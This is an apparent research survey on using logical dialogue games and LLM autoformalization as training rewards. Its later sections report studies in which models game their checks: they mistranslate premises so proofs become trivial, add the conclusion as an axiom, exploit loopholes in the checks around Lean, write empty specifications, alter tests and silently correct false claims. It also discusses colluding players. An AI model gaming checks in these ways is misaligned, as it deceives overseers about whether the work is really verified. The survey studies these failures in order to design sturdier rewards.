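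The framework was general, but the experiments used the jars again, mostly with seven jars, seven throws and n = 128. With 25 simulated searches per move, the original AlphaZero method did not find perfect play within 100 rounds in any of 15 runs. When the program kept its search statistics from one search to the next, it succeeded in about 35 rounds. The original method also found perfect play with 100 searches per move. All these runs used the same reward, so a correct win condition is not enough if the search rarely finds the winning moves.

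Xu and colleagues counted a mistake when a player gave up a winning position and the other player took advantage. This requires knowing the problem's solution. For problems without a known solution, they proposed rating each version of a player by its results against other versions, as in chess. In two small tests, the ratings jumped when the proponent found the best strategy. But these ratings only compare players with one another, and the players may all have missed the same refutation.

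A later paper, *Guessing Winning Policies in LTL Synthesis by Semantic Learning* (2023), deals with related games built from formulas about how a system must behave over time. It reports that an earlier reinforcement learning method scaled poorly to large practical formulas, and it uses learned guesses mainly as a starting point for an exact solver.

Xu and Lieberherr's agents were networks that took numbers or graphs as input and chose from a fixed list of moves, and none was a language model. The experiments support using the win condition as a reward, but they do not show that practice at these games would improve arguments in English.

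### Choosing sides

Lieberherr's group had first used the evaluation game with people. Abdelmeged wanted to run programming competitions in which each contestant submits a program that plays the game for a given claim. The contestants would test one another, so the organizer would not have to prepare the tests. The benchmarks for one 2013 competition took up 2.86 gigabytes compressed.

In an ordinary evaluation game, someone assigns the roles, so a player given the wrong side may lose without making a mistake. In a side-choosing game, each player first says whether the claim is true. If they disagree, each defends their own view. If they agree, they play twice and take turns as devil's advocate. Northeastern University's *Side-Choosing Games for Human Computation and Education* explains why a loss is a fault only if the player was not forced to take that side, since that player either chose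 the wrong side or failed to defend the right one.

Counting faults instead of wins also protects against cheating. Suppose the claim is true and three players all know how to defend it. Each pair plays twice, and the third player deliberately loses one game to help the second. Abdelmeged's example gives these totals:

| Player | Wins | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |

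Ranking by wins puts the second player ahead of the first, who did nothing wrong, while ranking by faults ties them for first place. Abdelmeged proved a general version of this for rankings in which winning never lowers a player's rank and losing never raises it. Such a ranking resists this kind of collusion exactly when it compares any two players only by games in which one of them committed a fault.

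Counting faults can leave more players tied for first place. In simulated tournaments of 10 to 30 players, Abdelmeged tried giving forced losers full credit, which has the same effect as counting faults when everyone plays the same number of games. In one design, this improved the best player's average rank from 3.4 to 1.9 but raised the average number of other players sharing first place from 1.1 to 3.5.

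In self-play, the same model plays both sides, so both copies will usually choose the same side and one will have to be forced to take the other. The choice shows the trainer whether the model rates the claim true or false, which a win or loss alone doesn't. In a simplified version of the game, Abdelmeged has a program rate the claim by playing both sides against itself. Players may also submit several objects for one "everything" or "something", and the result is then the fraction of plays that the proponent wins, which would be a finer reward than +1 or −1.

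However, fault counting would be a poor reward by itself. If the only scoring rule is that a player loses a point for each fault, a devil's advocate gets 0 whether it wins or loses, so it has no incentive to look for a refutation. The zero-sum reward provides that incentive. And if the devil's advocate was bound to lose, the baseline in the update formula already reduces the weight of that loss to zero. It seems better to train on wins and losses and use faults to compare the trained models. Collusion would be a concern in that comparison, because a model could recognize a partner from its moves. Abdelmeged mentions the names that players give to variables as one possible signal.

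Fault counting also cannot detect an error that all the players share. *Design and Secure Evaluation of Side-Choosing Games* (Xu and Lieberherr, 2016) describes groups whose members agree on how to defend a claim and never commit a fault against one another. A stronger outsider may still beat them all. Two copies of one model are an obvious example, since both may classify a false claim as true and fail to refute it.

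### The formula and the model come first

Someone has to write both the formula and the model before play begins. Persephone automates the step from a formula to a game, but people still had to turn the jar puzzle into a formula. The mistake described above shows how easily that can go wrong.

Whoever writes the formula also has to decide how much work to leave to the program that declares the winner. One of Abdelmeged's examples is the theorem that there is always a prime number between n and 2n. The proponent has to name such a number k. If "k is prime" is an atomic claim, the program has to test whether k is prime. But the formula can instead define prime as "for every j from 2 to k − 1, dividing k by j leaves a remainder". The opponent then has to look for a divisor, and the program only has to do one division. The game is attractive for training mainly because the players do the hard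 search and a simple program checks the result. AI safety debate builds on the same formula game, but has a judge settle the last claim.

The same arrangement can let the proponent win with a false thesis. Suppose the thesis is that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The opponent has a winning strategy, which is to name either factor. But if finding a factor takes more computation than the opponent has, the proponent wins every play, and more training may not change that.

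Other false wins come from habits that training can correct. With 0.7 in place of 0.5, the thesis in the arithmetic example is false, because at x = 0.55 no y brings the left side above 0.62. But an opponent who only tries 0 and 1 will always lose to a proponent who repeats the opponent's number. *Crowdsourcing Formal Science using Games and Logic* (Abdelmeged and Lieberherr, 2013) counts a successful defence as a proof only if the opponent is perfect, and otherwise as a small step towards one.

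Under best play, a win for the proponent shows that the formula is true in the model. Whether it is also true of the world depends on the model. Abdelmeged's example is a claim about which shape of a protein has the lowest energy, with the energies computed by a simulation. An error in the simulation could let a perfect proponent win with a false claim.

The game is most useful when each atomic claim is easy to check but the whole thesis is hard to settle, as often happens in arithmetic. In a small finite model, a program can evaluate the formula without any players. In many everyday disputes, the atomic claims themselves are hard to check. For example, a table of which policies are worth adopting would settle the thesis about cars in the city centre, but someone would have to settle that thesis first to fill in the table.

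## Ordinary sentences turned into formulas by a parser

The games described so far start from a formula that a person or a program has prepared, but people argue in sentences. *Logical Semantics, Dialogical Argumentation, and Textual Entailment* (Catta, Moot and Retoré, 2020) uses a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, to turn sentences into formulas. A dialogue game on the formulas then determines whether a short text entails a further sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the text is.

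### From words to a formula

Moot developed the parser, Grail. It gives every word a grammatical category, which determines what the word can combine with, and a meaning, which is a small function. *Towards argumentative semantics* (Retoré, 2018) shows how this kind of translation works for "Some club defeated Leeds".

- "Club" is a predicate, true of some things and false of others.
- "Defeated" needs two things, a winner and a loser. Combined with "Leeds", it becomes the predicate "defeated Leeds".
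- "Some" takes two predicates, P and Q, and returns "there is an x such that P(x) and Q(x)".

Putting "club" in place of P and "defeated Leeds" in place of Q gives

there is an x such that club(x) and defeated(x, Leeds)

The players can argue over this formula. It begins with "there is", so the first challenge is to ask which x. But "club" is now only a label, and nothing in the formula connects it with football, members or matches.

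### A Swede and a Nobel prize

The game uses challenges and defences much like those of Lorenzen and Lorenz. The proponent wins if it makes a move to which the opponent has no legal reply. Otherwise the opponent wins, so a proponent in a lost position gains nothing by stalling. Catta and colleagues proved that the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the thesis is valid in classical logic.

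Their examples come from FraCaS, a set of 346 short inference problems from the 1990s. MacCartney, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, put the problems into a form that programs can read. In one of them the text is "A Swede won a Nobel prize. Every Swede is a Scandinavian", and the question is whether a Scandinavian won a Nobel prize. With "won a Nobel prize" shortened to "won" and treated as a single predicate, the thesis is

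if some x is a Swede and won, then, if every Swede is a Scandinavian, some x is a Scandinavian and won

1. The proponent states the thesis. The opponent challenges it by stating the first premise, that some x is a Swede and won.
2. The proponent states the rest of the thesis. The opponent challenges that by stating the second premise, that every Swede is a Scandinavian.
3. The proponent states the conclusion, that some x is a Scandinavian and won. The opponent asks which x.
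4. The proponent has no name to give yet, so it asks the opponent which Swede won. The opponent has to pick someone, say Anna.
5. The proponent demands each half of that claim in turn, and the opponent states that Anna is a Swede and that Anna won.
6. The proponent applies the second premise to Anna. The opponent states that if Anna is a Swede, then Anna is a Scandinavian.
7. The proponent states that Anna is a Swede, which the opponent has already stated. The opponent has to answer that Anna is a Scandinavian.
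8. The proponent returns to the question in step 3 and answers that Anna is a Scandinavian and won. The opponent demands one half.
9. The proponent states that half, and the opponent has no move left.

The opponent's only real choices were which name to pick and which half to demand in step 8. The proponent wins whatever the opponent chooses, so the conclusion follows from the text.

Another of the four examples reverses the problem. A Scandinavian won and every Swede is a Scandinavian, so did a Swede win? The FraCaS answer is "Don't know". The opponent again names Anna, but never has to state that she is a Swede. If the proponent claims that Anna is a Swede and won, the opponent demands the first half and wins. (A careless opponent demands the second half and loses, which is the familiar false win.)

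"Don't know" also differs from "no", and a trainer who wants to reward it needs the results of two games, one for the sentence and one for its negation. The answer is "yes" if the proponent has a winning strategy for the sentence, "no" if the proponent has one for the negation, and "Don't know" if the proponent has neither.

### Four problems, mostly by hand

Catta and colleagues worked through four of the 346 problems and gave no accuracy figures. They turned the questions into statements and translated them into French by hand. They also worked out the winning strategies and the argument that the reversed problem has none themselves, and no program played against another. The chapter therefore shows that a parser and a complete dialogue game can be combined, but not how often the combination gets the right answer.

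How phrases with "the" are translated can also affect who wins. In one example "the survey" becomes "some survey", while in another "the report" becomes part of a longer predicate. Neither choice changes the answer to those problems. But if the text is "A delegate finished a survey" and the conclusion is "A delegate finished the survey", translating "the" as "some" makes the two formulas identical. The proponent then wins by repeating the opponent's moves, even though the delegate may have finished a different survey.

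Other researchers have tested logic-based systems more widely, using theorem provers instead of players. *Logical Inferences with Comparatives and Generalized Quantifiers* (2020) covers 126 FraCaS problems in three sections, and its system got 84% right on comparatives, its hardest section. *LangPro* (2017) describes a prover whose "entailment" and "contradiction" verdicts were wrong less than 3% of the time. For the same formula in classical first-order logic, a correct proof and a winning strategy must agree, by the completeness theorem. So these results suggest that a formal reward could be fairly reliable on short, carefully worded problems, but the players would add little to it.

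### Moves that an ordinary claim leaves open

Glanzberg (2012) argues in *Logical Consequence and Natural Language* that nobody can derive logic directly from a language. Someone first has to identify which words count as logical, then abstract away from the meanings of the others, and then idealize away much of how people talk. Each step requires some prior idea of what logic is for. Vladimír Svoboda and Jaroslav Peregrin call the criteria for a successful formalization "far from clear" in *Logical form and reflective equilibrium* and note that few people have tried to state them.

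In a dialogue game these choices appear as moves. Retoré's slides include the sentence "Every linguist speaks some African language" (slightly reworded here), which has two formulas. Under the first, the opponent picks a linguist and the proponent then picks a language. Under the second, the proponent must first pick a language that every linguist speaks. If Ann speaks only Swahili and Bob only Zulu, the proponent wins the first game and loses the second. FraCaS also lists "Every representative and client was at the meeting" twice, each time asking whether every representative was there, and answers "yes" on one reading and "don't know" on the other. In all, 41 of its answers are qualified in this or some other way.

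#### Picking an object

The opponent challenges "all" by picking an object, and people often disagree about which objects are eligible. In another of Retoré's examples, Alda says that every dog at the kennel next door barks day and night, and Bob answers "Not Rex". Alda may admit that she forgot Rex, or she may reply that Rex is her own dog and doesn't belong to the kennel. Lorenzen's formal game has no move for the second reply, because the opponent challenges the claim about Rex by stating that Rex is a dog at the kennel, and neither player can challenge an atomic claim like that one.

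Players can dispute the same move in generic statements such as "birds fly", even when everyone agrees on the range. If the formula is about all birds, the opponent picks a penguin and wins. If it is about some birds, the proponent picks a sparrow and wins, but could also win with "birds are flightless" by picking a penguin. Speakers mean something in between. When Alda says that dogs have four legs and Bob mentions Rex, she can answer that Rex had an accident and still maintain her claim. FraCaS treats "University graduates make poor stock-market traders" similarly. If Smith is a graduate, it follows that Smith is likely to be a poor trader, but not that Smith will be one.

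A presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted, can leave both players without a suitable move. "Both commissioners used to be in business" takes for granted that there are exactly two commissioners. If there are three, a sensible opponent would object to "both", but the game only allows challenges to parts of the formula. A translator can add "there are exactly two commissioners" to the formula. The proponent then loses, but would win by defending the formula's negation. Philosophers who follow P. F. Strawson hold that such a sentence is neither true nor false. They would want neither side to win, but these games have no draws.

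#### Repeating an atomic claim

The proponent often wins by repeating an atomic claim that the opponent has made. If the predicate is vague, a long series of these repetitions can lead to an absurd conclusion, even though no single step looks wrong. Suppose the opponent concedes that a city with one car is not congested, and that adding one car never makes an uncongested city congested. The proponent can apply the second concession repeatedly, adding one car each time, and eventually win with "a city with a million cars is not congested". In Hintikka's game, an opponent who refuses the second concession has to refute it by naming the exact number of cars at which congestion begins. Some later games instead give atomic claims degrees of truth.

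Word meanings cause trouble because the formal game ignores them. Glanzberg mentions the inference from "John is Bill's mother's brother's son" to "John is Bill's cousin". The inference is good, but the proponent loses because the opponent never states anything about cousins. One could add a definition of "cousin" as a premise, but for many words the definition is itself in dispute. *Sentence meaning as argumentative dialogues* (Catta, Mari and Retoré, 2018) gives a short example in which one speaker says that John is not a murderer. The other replies that he is, since he killed Mary. The first grants the killing but says that it was an accident. Under the formal rule, this exchange would end once the opponent challenged "John is not a murderer" by stating that he is one, because the proponent would have no answer.

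#### Premises that nobody stated

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, measured how often arguments about real texts rely on unstated premises. They took 150 problems from an existing test set, all labelled as having a conclusion that follows, and had three experts in logic or linguistics check each one. After reviewing the experts' answers, they judged that 44 conclusions followed from the stated premises, 64 followed only with an added premise, and 42 did not follow.

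In one of the 64, a man's parents consented on August 8 to doctors turning off his life support, and the conclusion is that he died on August 8. This follows only with the added premises that the doctors turned the machine off that same day and that turning it off always leads to death. The proponent wins if these premises are added, and otherwise loses on reaching an atomic claim that the opponent has never stated. The experts did not always agree on what to add. Given a text saying that Philip Morris makes Marlboro cigarettes, two accepted that it owns the brand, assuming that making a product involves owning it, but the third rejected that assumption. The reward for that thesis would depend on which expert wrote the premises.

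The most common error in the 42 failed problems, with 12 cases, was treating a report of a claim as if it established the claim. In one problem, the text says that the British Medical Association has warned of rising mental health problems in the young, and the conclusion is that those problems are rising. If the translator drops "the association has warned", the proponent wins.

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis suggest turning the repair work into a game in which one player builds watertight problems and the other looks for counterexamples. This would suit self-play because it would produce new theses. But someone would have to judge whether each counterexample was good, and the original checking took nearly six months. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) describes a dialogue system in which players may leave premises out, fill them in later and clear up the resulting misunderstandings.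 This lets the players argue about the gaps within the dialogue, but the system still starts from formalized arguments.

#### Words without a rule

The rules for "and", "or", "if", "not", "all" and "some" provide no way to challenge "probably", "because" or "should". A parser can drop such a word or make it part of a predicate, and either choice can produce a wrong result. *Combining Event Semantics and Degree Semantics for Natural Language Inference* (2020) lists the inference from "Probably the secretary admired the athlete" to "The secretary admired the ..." among its system's problem cases. If the parser drops "probably", the proponent can win this inference by repetition. Treating "probably admired" as a single predicate prevents that false win but removes any logical connection to "admired".

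Causal claims are no easier to parse. The FraCaS project included the sentence "When they opened the M25, traffic increased", about London's orbital motorway, but never supplied a question or an answer for it. The project noted that the temporal and causal sides of "when" are often very hard to separate. If the parser turns "when" into "and", the proponent can extract the claims that the M25 opened and that traffic increased, but cannot extract or defend the claim that one caused the other. Evaluative claims, like the one about closing the city centre to cars, usually enter the game as atomic claims, so the players have nothing to challenge.

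### Do sanctions rarely work?

"Sanctions rarely work" is a typical policy claim, short and debatable, with no obvious fault in its phrasing. To play Hintikka's game on it, someone has to supply a record of past sanctions. Suppose an invented record lists 100 cases. The target met every demand in 15, made a partial concession in another 20, and conceded nothing in 65.

Suppose also that "rarely" means "in fewer than a quarter of cases". Proportions are awkward for these games, because first-order logic has no general way to express "fewer than a quarter". (*LangPro* uses a stronger logic partly for the sake of phenomena that it calls "untameable" in first-order logic.) With exactly 100 cases, though, the claim can take the form

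not (there are 25 different cases in which sanctions worked)

The players swap roles at "not", so the opponent has to name 25 cases. The proponent then picks one, and a program looks up whether sanctions worked in that case. The result depends on what "worked" means.

| Sanctions work if the target makes | Cases that count | Winner under best play |
|---|---|---|
| Every concession demanded | 15 | Proponent |
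| At least a partial concession | 35 | Opponent |
| A concession it would not have made otherwise | 20 or 30, depending on the analyst | Proponent or opponent |

In the first row, at least ten of the opponent's 25 cases must be failures, and the proponent picks one of those. In the second row, the opponent can name 25 successes and cannot lose. The third row may be closest to what people mean by "work", but the record doesn't show what each target would have done without sanctions, so somebody has to judge that. If an analyst attributes 15 of the 35 concessions to other causes, 20 remain and the proponent wins, but if the analyst attributes only five to other causes, 30 remain and the opponent wins.

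All three readings are defensible, and the translator's choice among them doesn't depend on the players' skill. If a model could choose the reading, it would learn to choose the one that lets it win. That might look like good arguing, since human debaters also define terms in their own favor.

Like "work", "rarely" has no settled meaning, and the choice of meaning can change the winner whatever the facts about sanctions are. If "rarely" means fewer than 25 times, "sanctions rarely work" entails "United Nations sanctions rarely work". To challenge the conclusion, the opponent has to name 25 United Nations successes, which the proponent can then use against the opponent's own premise. If "rarely" means in fewer than a quarter of cases, the entailment fails, because all 15 successes could be among 20 United Nations cases.

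The same question arises in FraCaS with "few" and "many". MacCartney notes that in its answers, "few" apparently means a small number but "many" means a large proportion, and he disagrees about "many". A model trained on those answers would learn this difference as if it were a matter of logic.

### Meaning as the dialogues a speaker can win

Inferentialists reply that a sentence gets its meaning from how people use it in reasoning, that is, from what counts as a reason for it and what follows from it, rather than from a formula or from conditions in the world. The best-known version of this view is Robert Brandom's. *Giving And Asking For Reasons* (2002) applies it to the study of argument and warns against equating Brandom's "inference" with formal deduction. "The bank is to the right of the church, so the church is to the left of the bank" is a good inference with no hidden premise and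 no logical form to uncover.

Catta, Mari and Retoré apply this idea to dialogue games. They define the meaning of an asserted sentence as the set of all dialogues that begin with the sentence and that the speaker wins. A program can list these dialogues, whereas a sentence may be true in too many possible situations to list. The definition also makes finer distinctions than truth conditions do, since "A and B" and "B and A" are true in the same situations but lead to different dialogues.

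Even if winning dialogues constitute the meaning of a sentence, someone must find its logical form first, because the rules of these dialogues state how a player may question or answer an utterance "according to its main logical operator". A referee who doesn't know the main operator of "sanctions rarely work" cannot tell whether the opponent's first reply is legal. *Inferential Semantics as Argumentative Dialogues* uses a parser that maps each sentence to formulas for its possible meanings, and leaves a proper treatment of axioms, such as definitions of words, for later work.

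*Natural Language and Logical Consequence* defends inferentialism against Glanzberg in more detail. It argues that speakers who understand "and" already follow its logical rules. They infer "A" from "A and B", for example, and can give no further reason if asked why. So the logic of "and" is part of English, not something logicians add. *Considerations on Logical Consequence and Natural Language* (Sagi, 2020) also rejects Glanzberg's conclusion. Even if both papers are right, they offer limited help for a training run. The inferentialist defence covers only words that connect sentences, leaving aside "all" and "some", and it concedes that some translation into formal notation is still necessary. English may well contain a logic even if no program can extract it from an arbitrary sentence.

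A bolder design would replace the formulas with a list of inferences that speakers accept, which the referee would consult. The argument about the cousin would then win, as it should, and the speaker who says that John killed Mary by accident would have a legal reply. But someone would have to write the list and decide, for "sanctions rarely work", whether a partial concession counts against the claim. Brandom's theory bases the correctness of inferences on the practice of a whole community. In self-play the community would be only two copies of one model, and if both came to accept a bad inference, nothing in their own practice would count against it.

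Catta, Mari and Retoré's more promising suggestion is to learn from the disputes. A dialogue that breaks down over "murderer" reveals a missing axiom, here that murder requires intent, and they propose that a machine could learn axioms by searching for such dialogues. People could then use the game to find which words need a definition before they assign any rewards. The researchers add that a working system would need a very narrow topic and detailed dictionaries. Tax rules or a building code might be narrow enough, since officials have already defined many of the terms.

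## Formulas written by a language model

A language model will write a formula for almost any sentence, including sentences that a parser cannot handle. Models could then play formal games on ordinary claims, provided that each formula has the same meaning as its sentence.

### Faithful translations and valid proofs

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that nobody can judge a formula on its own. "Cube(A)" could be about cubes or rooms until someone states what "Cube" stands for. They define a formula as a faithful translation of a sentence if, given a vocabulary with stated meanings and a set of background assumptions, the formula holds exactly when the sentence is true.

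One sentence can have several faithful translations. For "Every student passed some exam", a translator may treat passing as a relation between a student and an exam, or treat "passed some exam" as a single property of a student. Brunello and colleagues accept both, but the two formulas produce different games. In the first, the opponent picks a student and the proponent has to name an exam. In the second, play reaches an atomic claim as soon as the opponent picks a student, so the opponent can't ask which exam the student passed.

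A proof can be valid even if its formulas are not faithful to the text they translate, because validity only requires that each step follow from the formulas. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) gives an example. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. Connecting them requires a rule that whoever won the most medals in a place won the most at the event held there. The model DeepSeek-R1 skipped the rule by translating the premise as "the United States won the most medals at the last Olympics". This made the premise and conclusion the same formula, so the proof was trivial and the proof checker accepted it.

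In a Lorenzen game, the opponent would concede that premise and the proponent would win by repeating it. The answer, "true", matched the answer key, so checking the answer would not have exposed the mistake. Brunello and colleagues list this as a general weakness of such tests, because wrong formulas can produce the right entailments.

### How often models game the translation

Kim and colleagues tested whether models exploit this gap. They count a translation error as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful translation would not, whatever the model intended. They gave two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 303 short logic problems (203 from the FOLIO test set and 100 from the Multi-LogiEval test set) and ran each condition three times. The models had to write their formulas and proofs in Lean, a language whose checker verifies proofs but accepts axioms, here the translated premises,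 without proof.

In the one-stage design, a model wrote the axioms, the conclusion and the proof together, and could answer "true", "false" or "uncertain". Two variants added pressure. One required the model to prove a specified answer or report failure, and ran each problem once in each direction. The other added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

In the two-stage design, the model first wrote only the axioms and the conclusion. It then received the original text along with these axioms and conclusion, which it was told not to change, and had to write the proof.

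| | GPT-5, one stage | GPT-5, two stages | DeepSeek-R1, one stage | DeepSeek-R1, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, FOLIO | 85.3% | 69.9% | 86.6% | 76.4% |
| Correct answers, Multi-LogiEval | 72.2% | 59.1% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| Correct when answering "true" or "false", FOLIO | 93.8% | 70.5% | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| Correct when answering "true" or "false", Multi-LogiEval | 98.2% | 90.9% | 96.7% | 82.8% |

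(The one-stage figures are for the version without added pressure, and all figures cover only the attempts that Lean accepted.)

Gaming was rare in the one-stage design. When the models had to prove a specified answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases instead of forcing a proof. Kim and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, examine 124 wrong answers from the one-stage runs, and it found an unfaithful translation in only 29. It found them more often with the hint (17 of 49 wrong answers) than without it (12 of 75).

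In the two-stage setup, GPT-5 added its own axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these runs, and in 59 the added axiom was the conclusion itself. Others included common knowledge missing from the text (17), inventions with no basis (13), and axioms that contradicted the rest, which makes anything provable (12). GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failing to prove the conclusion honestly, but it didn't always claim success afterwards. In the medal problem, it treated "in Tokyo" and "at the Olympics" as separate, failed to connect them, added the conclusion as an axiom, and then answered "uncertain".

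DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked axioms only twice. Its errors were in the first stage. In the medal problem, for example, it chose a reading that, according to its own reasoning trace, "would make the theorem trivial". The model judge missed that error and another in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six subtle errors that it had missed, so the reported rates of unfaithful translation may be too low.

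GPT-5's added axioms are easier to deal with in training than mistranslations, because a program can compare the axioms before and after the proof and give a reward of zero if they differ. This check can't detect a mistranslation in the first stage, and penalizing only the added axioms would make mistranslation relatively more rewarding.

### What changes when there is a reward

Kim and colleagues prompted their models but did not train them on the results. A model that rarely games the translation when asked for a proof may still learn to do so over thousands of rewarded attempts. Training runs on similar tasks suggest this risk is serious.

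*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes training a model to write Lean proofs. Around the 80th training step, the model's pass rate rose sharply because it had found loopholes in the checks around Lean. The developers wrote a stricter program to inspect the proofs and resumed training from that step, which largely suppressed the cheating. They could repair the fault because it was in the checking software.

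A weak specification resembles a bad translation because it fails to capture the intended task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a programming task whose formal specification required only that the result not be negative. A program can satisfy it by always returning the same non-negative number, and the model earned the full reward without solving the task. If the model also writes the specification, it can write one that any program satisfies. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore gives no reward for specifications such as "ensures true", which would otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification.

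Another remedy is to compare the model's formula with a correct one. *AIProver* (2026) gives a reward of 0.90 for a complete proof of a theorem that matches the reference translation, but 0.30 if the theorem does not match. An incomplete proof of a matching theorem earns 0.50, which is more than a complete proof of the wrong theorem. Program specifications can instead be checked by running tests. *AuXSpec* (2026) uses tests in its reward, and needed a rule to stop the model from altering a test case it had been given.

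An ordinary claim has no reference translation or set of tests. Reference translations can also be unreliable. Experts wrote the formulas in FOLIO, but Brunello and colleagues report a high rate of ambiguous and incorrect ones in part of it.

### False claims that come out true

A dialogue game needs false theses as well as true ones, and a translator has to keep the false ones false. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning. Each correct step was paired with a version that a language model had altered to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a false step is provable, the translator has repaired the mistake, which the paper calls silent correction. The test needs no reference translations, but it gives only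 a lower bound on unfaithfulness, because a translation can change a step's meaning without changing whether it is true.

All four systems fine-tuned for translation into Lean often silently corrected mistakes. Goedel, which was best at keeping true steps true, also did this most on the three harder sets of problems. The other four systems, general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. Their prompt told them not to correct mistakes, which may explain part of the difference.

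In the simplest case, a step claimed that 2 × 54 = 118, and one system translated it as a theorem with the correct product, 108. Other cases are harder to spot. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, but the altered step gave 51. The system Kimina translated this step with x as a whole number instead of a real number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption was impossible and any conclusion followed from it, including 51.

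In a dialogue game, each of these translations would give the proponent a winning strategy for a false thesis. They probably arise because developers train such systems to produce provable statements. A translator trained on the proponent's wins would also be rewarded for producing provable statements.

### Checking a translation without a correct one

The obvious check is to ask a strong model whether the formula matches the sentence. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, tested eight models on 460 mathematical statements, each with its Lean translation and enough context to fix its meaning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged whether a translation was faithful 93.1% of the time (averaged over faithful and unfaithful items). It was much worse at explaining its verdicts, and found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective translations.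 A reward depends mainly on the verdict, so the first figure matters more here.

The results were different when Feng and colleagues removed the context. In 85 cases, the statement could then be read in two ways, and the translation was faithful under only one of them. Astra identified the ambiguity in only 28.2% of these cases. Usually it gave a definite verdict based on one reading. Everyday claims rarely come with a paragraph that fixes their meaning, so a judge of their translations would often face the same ambiguity.

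Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a model for the translating but leave the comparison to a program. Their round trip has four steps:

1. A model translates a sentence into a formula.
2. In a fresh call, the model translates the formula back into English.
3. In another fresh call, it translates that English into a second formula.
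4. A solver determines whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

If they are not, a model identifies which translation went wrong and repairs it, for up to three rounds. Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from the Texas legal codes. A separate, much smaller language model then compared each rule with its English back-translation. The researchers counted a rule as drifted if that model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory.

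| Rules and translator | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair | Drift if equivalent | Drift if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Rules that failed the check thus drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's translations without seeing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The sample is small, but it suggests that the check rejects many good translations. This is acceptable for training, because there are plenty of other sentences to use.

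Agreement between the two formulas is evidence that the first one preserves the rule's meaning, because an accidental change would usually have to survive two further translations. It is not proof, because the second formula is derived from the first and not from the original sentence. Suppose the rule is "No one may hunt deer at night or from a vehicle", and the first formula leaves out the vehicle. The English back-translation will then say only that no one may hunt deer at night, and the second formula will match the first. The round trip therefore catches an error only if one of the later steps fails to reproduce it.

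Repair did not make the check noticeably worse. Across the four rows, the number of rules that passed rose from 258 to 378 of 453, while the share of passing rules that had drifted stayed at about 15%. But training puts much more pressure on a check than three rounds of repair do. A translator rewarded for agreement could earn the reward by leaving out whatever is difficult to translate back, much as a model can earn a reward with an empty specification.

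An ambiguous sentence needs a different kind of check, since two faithful translations of it may differ in meaning. For example, programmers sometimes use "positive" to mean greater than zero and sometimes to mean zero or more. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes a system for statements about what a piece of code does. A model proposes five formulas and scores how well each matches the sentence. The system runs the code to see which formulas hold, then keeps the highest-scoring one that holds and the highest-scoring one that fails. If both score high enough, the system finds a concrete case on which they differ and asks the programmer what should happen in that case.

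On the main set of 416 tasks, the share of returned formulas that were right rose from 75% to 91.6% with the small model Qwen2.5-Coder. Nearly all of that gain came from returning no formula for about 70 tasks, which a trainer could also do by dropping the thesis. The questions to the programmer contributed little, since only nine of the 416 tasks led to one that could have produced the right formula, and a program that knew the answer stood in for the programmer. The system did badly on 66 deliberately false statements. Only 5 of the 22 formulas it returned with Qwen2.5-Coder were right, and 38 of the 62 it returned with the larger model GPT-oss. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards statements that look valid, which resembles silent correction.

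### Who should translate?

None of these studies compares different translators inside a dialogue game. What follows is analysis of the incentives, except where it cites a finding.

A player is the worst choice of translator. If the proponent translates its own thesis, the reward encourages it to choose any formula it can win with. Under Lorenzen's rules, it could translate every sentence as "if p, then p" and never lose. If the opponent translates, it can turn every sentence into a bare atomic claim, which the proponent cannot state. Subtler gaming, such as choosing a convenient meaning for "sanctions work", would be harder to detect. Kim and colleagues found little gaming in the one-stage design, but their models gained nothing by gaming.

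A translator that receives no reward and does not change during training removes that incentive. The players then earn rewards for arguing well about whatever formula they get. Random translation errors do limited harm. If errors reverse the rightful winner in a fraction f of the plays on a thesis, the expected reward under best play is multiplied by 1 − 2f. With f = 0.1, a true thesis earns 0.8 on average instead of 1, and a false one earns −0.8 instead of −1, so the average reward still has the correct sign.

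If the translator makes the same error every time it translates a given sentence, the errors do not average out, and the players will learn them as if they were facts. The problem is worse if the players also write the sentences, because a proponent could learn to assert false ones, such as 2 × 54 = 118, that the translator turns into true formulas. It is therefore safer to take the sentences from another source and settle the vocabulary before translation starts. Brunello and colleagues report that current models translate well when the vocabulary is supplied. The round trip is also more trustworthy when the translator is fixed, because the translator is not being trained to pass it.

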